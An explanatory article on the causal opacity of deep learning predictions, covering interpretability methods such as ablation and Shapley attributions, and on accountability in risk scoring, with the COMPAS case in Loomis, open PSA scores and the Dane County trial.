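# Why deep learning predictions are hard to trace to their causes, and what this does to trust and accountability

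## What it means to trace a prediction to its causes

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. It might turn a chest X-ray into the probability of a disease, a loan application into a credit score, or a sentence into a prediction of the next word. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but no programmer writes the rules that connect input to output. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. The trained model can predict very well, but its makers usually cannot say what caused a particular prediction in terms that someone else could check, so people call it opaque, or a black box. Research in explainable AI tries to reduce this opacity.

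Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use software predictions when making decisions about people, and a person who loses a loan or a job may want to know why. "Why" can mean quite different things here. A programmer can answer some versions of the question in a second, but others require studying the world outside the computer and can't be answered by inspecting the network.

### Every step is on record

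A network's units sit in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation, and it goes on to the next layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the whole computation in one line:

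a(0) = x,  a(l) = f_l(a(l−1)) for l = 1, …, L,  y = a(L)

Here x is the input, L the number of layers, f_l the function that layer l computes with its weights, and y the output.

A computer can store every activation in a network as it makes a prediction, and the same input and weights produce the same numbers again, with two small exceptions. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating an output exactly also requires the same random numbers. Fast hardware rounds its calculations, so results can vary slightly with how the computation is batched. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, repeated measurements on three small language models with different batching, and the measured effects on the gap between two candidate answers' scores changed by at most 0.125 to 0.5, depending on the model. In both cases, an engineer with access to the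 machine can still see everything it computed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes neural networks as complete causal graphs that account in full for how any valid input becomes an output, a kind of account that physiologists don't have of the human body.

People still lack a description of the prediction that they can use. Zachary Lipton proposed a strict test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation. At one multiplication a second without breaks, a network that uses each of its million weights once would take eleven and a half days, and one with a billion weights almost 32 years. The person would end up with a very long list of products, most of them without a name. Each symbol in a rule-based program stands for something, but Facchini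 and Termine point out in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that a network's weights are simply the values that made the prediction error small.

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can read off how it reaches each output. This depends more on the model's size and the meaning of its parts than on the type of model. A decision tree with thousands of branches fails Lipton's test, and a small enough neural network passes.

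### Causes of the prediction and causes of the outcome

People often confuse two causal questions about a prediction. The first is what in the input and the network produced the output. The second is whether the feature the model relies on causes the predicted outcome in the world.

Lipton illustrates the difference with an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will score well on test pictures from the same collection. An object's color then fully explains why the model labels it a basketball, but being orange doesn't make it one. A feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data without causing it is called a shortcut.

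Credit scores can come from models that are easy to interpret. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, has used logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, and gave interpretability as one reason for the choice. One of its inputs is the debt ratio. Lipton notes that a borrower can improve this ratio by periodically asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. The change in the ratio raises the score, so the ratio is a cause of the score, but the formula doesn't show whether the borrower has become more likely to repay.

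Facchini and Termine call the two kinds of ignorance access opacity and link opacity. Access opacity is difficulty in understanding the system's structure and workings. Link opacity is the system's failure to provide what its user needs to know about the phenomenon it models. They imagine a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations in a genome lead to a disease. A readable decision tree and a deep network may be equally opaque to this biologist, since neither reveals the mechanism by which the mutations lead to the disease.

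In the cases ahead, a causal explanation of a prediction identifies the inputs and internal steps that produced the model's output and would have changed it had they been different. People often also want to know what causes the thing being predicted, and a common mistake is to give them the explanation of the model's output instead.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. One level is association; for example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Sales records are enough to estimate this association, which is written as p(y|x), the probability of y given that one observes x.

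The question "What would happen if the shop doubled its prices?" is about an intervention. Its answer is written p(y|do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it. Old sales records alone are not enough to answer it, because earlier price rises happened under different market conditions, and customers were reacting to those conditions too. The third level is the counterfactual, such as what Joe would earn today had he finished college, given that he left after two years and given his current earnings. The notation Y_x(u) stands for the value Y would have taken in case u had X been x, where u covers everything else about Joe that the imagined change leaves alone. To compute it, one infers u from what actually happened, changes X, and works out the consequence, as Karimi (2026) explains in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*.

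| Level | Notation | Asked about a lender's model | Asked about the world | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | p(y\|x) | Do refusals go with late payments? | Do late payers default more often? | Records of past cases |
| Intervention | p(y\|do(x)) | If an auditor deletes the late payments from many files, how many refusals turn into approvals? | If a scheme prevented late payments, would defaults fall? | An experiment, or records plus causal assumptions |
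| Counterfactual | Y_x(u) | Would this applicant have got the loan without the late payment on file? | Would this borrower have repaid if that bill had gone out on time? | For the model, a second run on the same file; for the world, knowledge of the mechanisms |

Each level of Pearl's scheme requires much more causal knowledge than the one below it. As *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) summarises the scheme, conditional probabilities require no causal assumptions, interventions typically require a graph of which variable depends on which, and counterfactuals require detailed knowledge of the mechanisms. Someone who can answer the counterfactual question can answer the other two, but answers at a lower level don't settle questions at a higher one. Passive observation alone, for example, never yields the effect of an intervention, however large the data set.

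Some invented numbers show how far apart seeing and doing can lie. Half of a lender's customers have unstable work. Of these, 80 per cent have taken out a payday loan, and 40 per cent default whether they took one or not. Of the customers with steady work, 20 per cent have taken out a payday loan and 10 per cent default, again whether they took one or not. In the lender's records, 34 per cent of those with a payday loan default, against 16 per cent of those without. The effect of an intervention follows from a formula that Pearl gives for the case where a third variable Z (here, the kind of work) influences both X and Y:

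p(y|do(x)) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25

The default rate is 25 per cent with or without the payday loan, so a ban on payday loans would prevent no defaults.

If a network trained on these records, with no information about anybody's work, learns well, it will output 34 per cent for customers with a payday loan and 16 per cent for the rest. Deleting the payday loan from a customer's file lowers the output by 18 points, so the entry in the file causes the prediction, even though the loan does not cause the default. A customer who hears only that the entry causes the prediction may well conclude, wrongly, that the loan causes default. The formula is right only if the kind of work is the sole common cause. Pearl observes that the data cannot test that assumption in a graph of this shape, so it has to be judged by what people know about borrowers.

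Questions about the world face a further obstacle at the top level, because nobody can observe how patients who took a drug would have done without it. An auditor can do almost exactly that with a network, by altering one entry in the file and running the computation again with the same weights. Mueller counts this as the great advantage of studying networks. Joshi and colleagues, more cautiously, hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable. The disagreement seems smaller than it sounds. It is easy to set a known number to another value and observe the output, but much harder to check a claim such as "the model would have refused had it recognised the request as dangerous". Someone must first find the numbers that amount to recognising danger, and the evidence may fit several candidates equally well (the problem of identifiability).

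### A refusal that neither cause explains

Even with complete access to a model, rerunning it with one thing changed can mislead. Suppose a lender refuses credit to anyone who has missed a payment in the past year or whose debts exceed a set share of income. If both are true of an applicant, removing either one alone still leaves a refusal, so changing one at a time would make both seem irrelevant.

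Courts use a "but for" test for such questions. In a civil case, Pearl recalls, the defendant is liable for an injury if, more likely than not, it would not have occurred but for the defendant's act. If we remove the missed payment, the sum is still 1 and the loan is still refused. The same happens if we bring down the debts instead. The test therefore identifies no cause, even though the two marks are the only things the rule uses and an applicant with neither gets the loan.

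Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one cause and each would have been enough on its own. In the classic example, which Mueller takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The same thing happens in neural networks. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs, both set to 1, whose output has already reached its maximum. Setting either input alone to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a slight change in an input, is zero for both inputs when their sum exceeds 1, so methods that rely on it assign no importance to either input.

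To fix this, they compared the case with a reference input, such as an applicant with no marks, and divided the whole difference in output among the inputs. An attribution is a number given to each input or internal part for its share in an output. One principled way to set it is the Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time. If we start from an applicant with no marks and add the missed payment first, it causes the refusal and the debts add nothing. If we add the debts first, they get all the credit. On average each receives half, which is clearly better than giving both zero.

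It still leaves out something the applicant needs. Compare the lender's rule with a more lenient one that refuses only when both marks are present:

| Missed payment (x1) | High debts (x2) | Refuse if x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | Refuse if x1 + x2 ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Under the lenient rule, the mark added last causes the refusal, so the averages are again one half and one half. The two rules give identical attributions but lead to opposite advice. Removing either mark gets the applicant the loan under the lenient rule, but removing only one doesn't help under the strict rule. The attributions also depend on which reference applicant the analyst chooses. If the reference applicant also has high debts, the strict rule refuses both applicants, so there is no difference to divide and both attributions are zero.

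The full causal answer is that either mark was enough for the refusal, neither was necessary, and only removing both would have changed it. Two numbers alone don't convey this. To find it out, someone has to try all four combinations of the two inputs.

### From two inputs to millions of weights

The number of combinations doubles with each part added. Yavuz, working with small language models, tested all 4,096 subsets of each chosen group of 12 neurons (single units of the network). Before choosing each group in the main experiment, Yavuz had tested 300 neurons one at a time. The number of subsets of those 300 is about 2 followed by ninety zeros, far more than any computer will ever run. Mueller says that testing all combinations is not feasible, even with fast approximations, and suggests searching step by step for the most informative ones. Such a search can succeed, but there is no guarantee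 that it will find every important combination.

The pattern in the credit example also appears in real networks. Yavuz took questions that need an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer Scar, and overwrote 12 chosen neurons with the values they take when the question only asks for the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then scored the intermediate answer (Simba) above the correct one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never did this. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the change alone. The models are small, and the measure was the gap between two scores. Yavuz did not check whether the separate subsets also changed the text the model wrote. Still, someone who found only one of those subsets would have identified a real cause but misjudged how much depended on it.

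A related problem arises when one part of the network compensates for the loss of another. Given an unfinished sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink, the early language model GPT-2-small completes it with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that move information between words, play a large part in producing the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing these backup heads as well causes 1.9 times the total damage from removing each head alone. A test on the intact network can give a backup head the same score as a head that has nothing to do with the task.

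The term "backup" is disputed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no new mechanism activates after a removal. On their account, some components act as counterweights all along, and the response of these components changes linearly with the strength of the intervention. Of the 81 directions they examined in four newer models, 68 fit this pattern. They studied a different task, so the result does not settle whether the same is true of GPT-2. On either account, the small drop after a removal is a poor measure of how much the removed heads contributed.

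Following the record link by link from input to output can misidentify a cause, because the last step in a chain may not depend on the first even when each step depends on the one before it. In an example Mueller borrows, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but nobody would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. A network has a vast number of routes between an early unit and the output, and some cancel others, so every link in an account may be correct even though the output does not depend on the unit where the account begins.

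Finding the parts of a model that affect a prediction may not reveal what those parts represent. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, so the answer depends on them. Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' values with those they take for other countries' capitals, and almost nothing changed. The values hardly differ from one question to the next, and there was no sign that the neurons hold information about a particular capital such as Paris.

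### Secrecy, skill and scale

This difficulty is separate from a company's refusal to share its formula, though public debate often treats the two as one. Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 article, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguishes them. In Facchini and Termine's summary, it identifies three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the way algorithms operate at the scale of application. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) puts the third more strongly, as a fundamental mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world. On that reading, the numbers are hard to interpret both because there are so many of them and because they are in the wrong form for a human reader.

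In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020) makes a parallel division into proprietary, complex and natural opacity, and asks what the law can do about each. A court can deal with proprietary opacity by ordering the owner to produce the information. For complex systems, which often grow over the years as different people add to them, judges and governments can call in experts, as they do with other technical matters. Neither a court order nor an expert is enough for systems with natural opacity, such as deep networks. Chesterman sees three options for these: develop new forms of explanation, accept that some machine-made decisions cannot be explained, or keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. Which option is right, and for whom, depends as much on the purpose of explanations as on the networks.

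Experiments by Yavuz and by Gong and colleagues partly explain how models arrive at particular answers, so Chesterman goes too far in describing some deep learning methods as impossible to explain in a way that humans can comprehend. But the experiments are laborious, cover narrow tasks in small models and leave gaps, so they explain a good deal less than a court or a patient might want.

The most important distinction for the rest of this subject is between proprietary and inherent opacity. Proprietary opacity is not knowing how a model works because its owner keeps it secret. Inherent opacity is what a competent specialist would still not understand with full access to the model's code, weights and data. A system can have both kinds, while a simple formula kept secret has only the proprietary kind.

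Disclosure is useful even when it leaves a model hard to understand, because nobody outside the company can rerun a case with one entry changed unless they have access. Chesterman notes that being able to run such tests is an advantage algorithms have over people. An employer who preferred a man to a woman is unlikely to admit bias and may not be aware of it. Auditors with access to an algorithm can alter its parameters and see whether the result changes.

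How opaque a system is also depends on who is looking at it and why. Facchini and Termine mention researchers on human vision who find deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built roughly like a brain could perform the task, which is not what a loan applicant wants to know.

### The causal model that nobody has

Karimi proposes that explainable AI should explicitly treat its questions as causal and adopt causal methods. The field has produced so many techniques, with so little agreement on what counts as success, that researchers now write surveys of its surveys. Many blame this on the lack of a correct answer against which to check an explanation. Karimi replies that the true causal model of the system provides one. In Pearl's framework, such a model lists the variables, gives an equation for how each depends on its direct causes and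 on outside influences, and specifies how probable those influences are.

Karimi reduces the field to six questions. Two are about what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. Two are about how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about why the model made a particular decision and why a different input would have changed it. He then argues for two theorems. The first is that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six questions completely. The second is that anyone whose model differs from the true one in any equation, or in the probabilities of the outside influences, must get at least one question wrong.

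The first result comes close to restating what a causal model is. The second depends mainly on the assumption that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. If so, a wrong model must fail on at least one of them, but a person with one question does not necessarily need the whole model. The refused applicant above got a complete answer from running a two-term rule four times, without any theory of who misses payments or why.

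Karimi concedes that knowledge of the true causal model is "rarely accessible" in real applications. He treats that model as an ideal for comparison, as statisticians compare real classifiers with a best possible one that they hardly ever have. Hidden common causes, like the unstable work in the payday-loan example, can make one thing look like the cause of another. The number of cases needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even with unlimited observational data, several causal graphs often fit.

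These obstacles mainly affect causal questions about the world. For questions about the network, the true causal model is the network itself, and its owner has every equation. Karimi accepts this when he calls the study of a network's internal mechanisms a case of exact causal discovery. But nobody can follow billions of small steps, so researchers must group them into larger variables that people understand. Causal questions about the network are therefore hard because there is too much detail and no agreed way to condense it, while those about the world are hard because the detail is missing, and even a perfect understanding of the network would not supply it.

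Some critics doubt that equations over variables are the right way to represent causes. People reason about objects, forces and intentions. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done instead, which is hard to write as a change to one variable. Karimi accepts the objection and treats the question as open. He also allows that explanations based on association alone can be good enough for spotting a pattern, a bias or an anomaly. When someone plans to act on the explanation, by changing a treatment or telling an applicant what to correct, he asks for at least an approximate causal model, refined with the people who will use it.

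## Judges given a secret score and judges given an open one

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, is a clear example of proprietary opacity. Loomis challenged a sentence that took account of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. COMPAS is a formula, not a deep neural network, though it often comes up in debates about AI. Loomis couldn't find out how it worked because its owner wouldn't disclose it.

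Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial court ordered a report on his background, which came with a COMPAS assessment. Northpointe (now called equivant) had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place, manage and treat offenders. The tool uses an interview and data from the criminal file to rate, on a scale from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

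The report warned that risk scores should not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment tools, which together suggested "that you're extremely high risk to re-offend". The two consecutive sentences added up to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

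Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the method was secret, and that using the score meant judging him by the behaviour of a group and taking his gender into account.

Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighs the factors. An expert for the defence testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it scored everyone alike and then compared each offender with others of the same gender. The justices didn't know which account was right, though someone at Northpointe could presumably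 have told them easily, and they still decided that using gender makes the scores more accurate.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis without dissent. On secrecy, it reasoned that he could see the scores, check a list of 21 questions and answers behind them (one recorded 12 earlier arrests), and argue that other information proved the scores wrong. This answers only part of the objection, because Loomis could correct a wrong entry but had no way to show that the correction would change his score.

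The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider it, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS assessment has to set out these limits in writing, along with five warnings:

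- The owner has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and arrives at scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
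- Its developers made it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A judge learns from the first warning that information is missing, but not how much less the score should count as a result.

### A secret formula that three rules can match

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote the formula for the violence score from the company's documentation. With numbers added to tell the weights apart, it reads:

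violence score = −w1 × age − w2 × age at first arrest + w3 × history of violence + w4 × vocation and education + w5 × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, which COMPAS computes from groups of questionnaire answers. The documentation lists the questions in each group but not the weights or how the answers are combined. If the formula is right, the missing details would fit on a page or two, and anyone who had them could reproduce a score with a calculator.

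The formula may not be right. Rudin and colleagues tested it on records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. People whose current arrest is their first should have the lowest scores for their age. If the formula simply multiplies age by a weight, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. The line bends in the Broward data, where each extra year of age lowers the raw violence score by about 0.205 up to the age of 22, by 0.070 from then until about 35, and by less after that.

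ProPublica and Rudin and colleagues both tried to infer how COMPAS calculates its scores, which the company could have published. ProPublica's analysis, which assumed a linear relationship, concluded that COMPAS gives black defendants higher scores even when their criminal history and sex are the same. Rudin and colleagues call that conclusion invalid, but they can't confirm their own reconstruction either, because they had none of the answers behind two of the five subscales.

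Even the number of inputs is disputed. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) gives it as 137. The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six, and that most of the 137 are used in a separate assessment of what help an offender needs.

Dressel and Farid found that a simple weighted formula predicts almost as well as COMPAS with much less information, using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS was correct for 65.4 per cent of defendants and a formula with seven inputs for 66.6 per cent.

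*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) uses if-then rules instead of weights. Its algorithm searches for the best short list of rules and proves that no other list of the same kind does better on the training data, after a small penalty for each extra rule. For the Broward data, it found three rules, which predict a new offence within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, the list predicts no new offence. Its predictions were right in 66.5 per cent of cases, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS.

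The company objected that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their two-input formula on the same data, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. This objection doesn't apply to the three rules, because Angelino and colleagues measured accuracy on defendants whom the algorithm had not seen while choosing its rules. But all these figures come from one county, and the rules might do worse elsewhere. equivant also said the near-tie confirmed that COMPAS predicts about as well as a good tool should. That may be true, but it doesn't justify keeping the formula secret.

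Dressel and Farid had also reported that groups of untrained people recruited online predict about as well as COMPAS. Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed their data and found the groups overconfident. When a statistical model gave defendants a 70 per cent probability of reoffending, close to 70 per cent of them did. The groups' estimates were much further off on this measure, called calibration. This is a reason to prefer formulas to untrained people, but not to prefer COMPAS to simpler formulas, since Bansak's models used just seven inputs and the more complex of the two did only slightly better.

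In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on risk scores in criminal justice and suggest why complexity doesn't help more. Machine learning gains most on images, sound and text, which contain intricate patterns, but a risk score usually uses only a handful of facts, such as age, record and employment. They find that most tools in use are old-fashioned statistical formulas, and they could identify only one deployed system that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

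The three rules predict about as well as COMPAS, but they can't show why Loomis scored high, because two models can each be right about two-thirds of the time and still disagree about many individuals. The rules do make it hard to argue that courts need a secret formula to predict accurately. People can also read the rules and object to them. For example, they predict that a 20-year-old man with no record will reoffend, but that he won't once he turns 21. A defendant could object to the use of his sex as well as to the age cutoff.

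### What disclosure would have given Loomis

With the full formula and his answers, Loomis's lawyer could have recomputed the scores and looked for mistakes. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* describes the case of a Mr Rodríguez, who lost a bid for parole after a COMPAS error. The lawyer could also have changed one answer at a time to see which ones made the bars so high. One question on the form is about how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage compared with other people. If the answer had raised Loomis's score, he could have argued that a judge should not hold it against him.

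A score describes how often people with similar answers reoffended, so the formula would not have shown whether Loomis himself was going to reoffend. It also would not have shown what causes crime. Angelino and colleagues give the same warning about their own rules, saying that nobody should use them to make policy because they are not causal models.

If COMPAS had been a deep network, Northpointe could have disclosed every weight and Loomis would still have lacked a statement such as "each earlier arrest adds this much". A given answer always adds the same amount to a weighted sum, but its effect in a deep network can depend on all the other answers. Rudin and colleagues count 26 questionnaire items that feed into the general risk score, besides the two ages. Even if each item had only two possible answers, there would be 2^26, or about 67 million, combinations, which a computer could run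 but no judge could read as a rule.

A single defendant's score is easier to explain. An expert with access to the network could change each of the 26 answers in turn, then each of the 325 pairs, and list the changes that lower the score. This list would correctly show how different answers would have lowered Loomis's score, which is more than he got from the real COMPAS. It could miss combinations of three or more answers, and it would not show whether the network scores other people by the same standard. Disclosure would therefore have solved most of the problem with the actual formula, and would have reduced it with a network of this size. The same method would explain far less about a network that reads X-rays, where the inputs are thousands of pixels instead of 26 answers.

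### An open score, worked out by hand

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a risk score with a published formula. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development. Judges use it at the first hearing after an arrest, when they set the terms of someone's release before trial. This is earlier in a case than Loomis's judge used COMPAS. The PSA has nine inputs: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, and six facts about past convictions, jail or prison sentences and missed court hearings. It does not use race or gender. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights seem to be logistic regression coefficients, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

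The PSA produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court hearing, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. The published points for missing a hearing are:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
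| Any missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

A total of 0 points gives a final score of 1, 1 point gives 2, 2 points give 3, 3 or 4 points give 4, 5 or 6 points give 5, and 7 points give 6.

A defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one missed hearing last year gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, which gives a score of 4. If a clerk had recorded two missed hearings by mistake, the total would be 6 and the score 5, and the defence lawyer could prove the effect of the error by redoing the calculation by hand.

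The same arithmetic shows what the score would be if the facts were different. Without the missed hearing, the defendant would have 2 points and a score of 3. Removing only the pending charge or only the conviction would leave 3 points, but the score would still be 4. Removing both would lower the score to 3. As with the loan applicant who had two marks against them, changing one fact at a time makes both the charge and the conviction look irrelevant, but here anyone can see why from the conversion rule.

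A second step turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release with a monthly phone call. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) explains that local officials choose which recommendation goes with which scores, to fit their policy goals, the law and their resources. The scores estimate risk, while the recommendation also includes the officials' decision about how much risk to accept. An open system lets a defendant distinguish the estimate from that decision.

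### Scores shown at random in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history, on which they were based. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers could add information. The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

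The printout made no apparent difference to how many people judges released without cash bail. The interim data cover 1,891 cases, 948 with the PSA and 943 without. In each group, judges released 705 people on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court with no money to pay. The others had to deposit cash bail to get out.

Those equal totals conceal changes in both directions, which emerge from the counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

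| PSA recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing it | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 75.5 per cent of cases, compared with 69.9 per cent when they didn't see it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. But their error rate stayed the same. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or a signature bond on someone who would have misbehaved without cash bail. Following the PSA automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

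*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which point the same way. Among people with a score of 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 per cent when it was not. An increase in bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28 per cent of all defendants in the PSA group and 27 per cent in the other group went on to new criminal activity, a difference that chance can easily explain. The PSA also had no significant effect on missed hearings, violence, days in jail or racial disparities.

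Griffin and colleagues think two reasons are likely, though not certain. First, the PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County. Defendants with high risk scores for missing a hearing missed only modestly more hearings than those with low scores. Second, the type of bail hardly affected what defendants did. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent would misbehave under one kind of bail and not under another, so better predictions could have improved little.

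The trial compared an open score with no score, so it can't show how judges would have treated a secret one, and the modest effect is not evidence against openness. It does show that judges given a formula they can check by hand may follow it somewhat more often without making better decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reach a similar conclusion about the wider research, in which risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

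### Eight judges and a hypothetical

Yacoby and colleagues studied whether judges would use the score better if it came with an explanation. They recruited eight sitting judges, with an average of 16 years' service, from two American states that use the PSA. Over video calls, the judges thought aloud as they decided whether to release invented defendants modelled on real cases from Iowa. They first saw the facts and the PSA's recommendation. They then saw counterfactual explanations, which listed single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision.

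The researchers hoped that this would show judges how sensitive the tool was. If the recommendation depended on one old conviction, a judge might ask what the conviction was for, or trust the score less. Instead, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts. One judge read that the recommendation would change if the defendant had missed one hearing instead of two, and concluded that the defendant had now missed only one. Others were baffled that the same person could have both a better and a worse record.

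After four judges had made this mistake, the researchers gave the next four a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea back correctly, but they got confused again when they looked at cases. Once the researchers cleared up the confusion, the judges ignored the explanations and kept their original decisions. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"

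Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges are used to counterfactuals from the "but for" test, which they use to ask what a person could have done differently. The explanations instead changed a defendant's past, which was fixed by the time of the hearing, to show how the formula worked. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it against alternatives.

A simpler reading is that the explanations gave information few of the judges needed. Most of them said they looked mainly at the charge and the record and only glanced at the scores. One never looked at the recommendations when deciding real cases. A judge who has not relied on a recommendation has no reason to change a decision after learning how easily the recommendation could have been different. Judges may describe their own reasoning inaccurately, and two who claimed to focus on the details also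 described deferring to the PSA in some cases. Eight people deciding invented cases, with no lawyers present, can't show how judges in general would respond. But the agreement among them is striking, and a tool designer who expected explanations to correct over-reliance would have been wrong about all eight.

One judge's complaint shows that a judge can misunderstand a score even when its formula is public. The judge objected that a young defendant with no criminal history scored 2 rather than 1 for the risk of a new arrest. Under the published formula, being 22 or younger adds two points, which convert to a score of 2. The judge worked in a district that uses the PSA but apparently didn't know this. The judge would have learned more from one sentence on the printout, "one step higher because of age", than from a list of hypothetical defendants.

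### Weighing a score, giving reasons and hearing the reply

To decide how much weight a score deserves, a judge mainly needs to know how often it is right about people like the defendant. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, with values from 0.64 to 0.73. They add that very few studies report calibration, though a judge who reads "high risk" would surely want to know whether it means a 30 or a 70 per cent chance. A judge couldn't learn any of this by reading the formula. Researchers found the PSA's weakness in Dane County by comparing scores with what people later did, and they could have tested a secret formula or a deep network in the same way.

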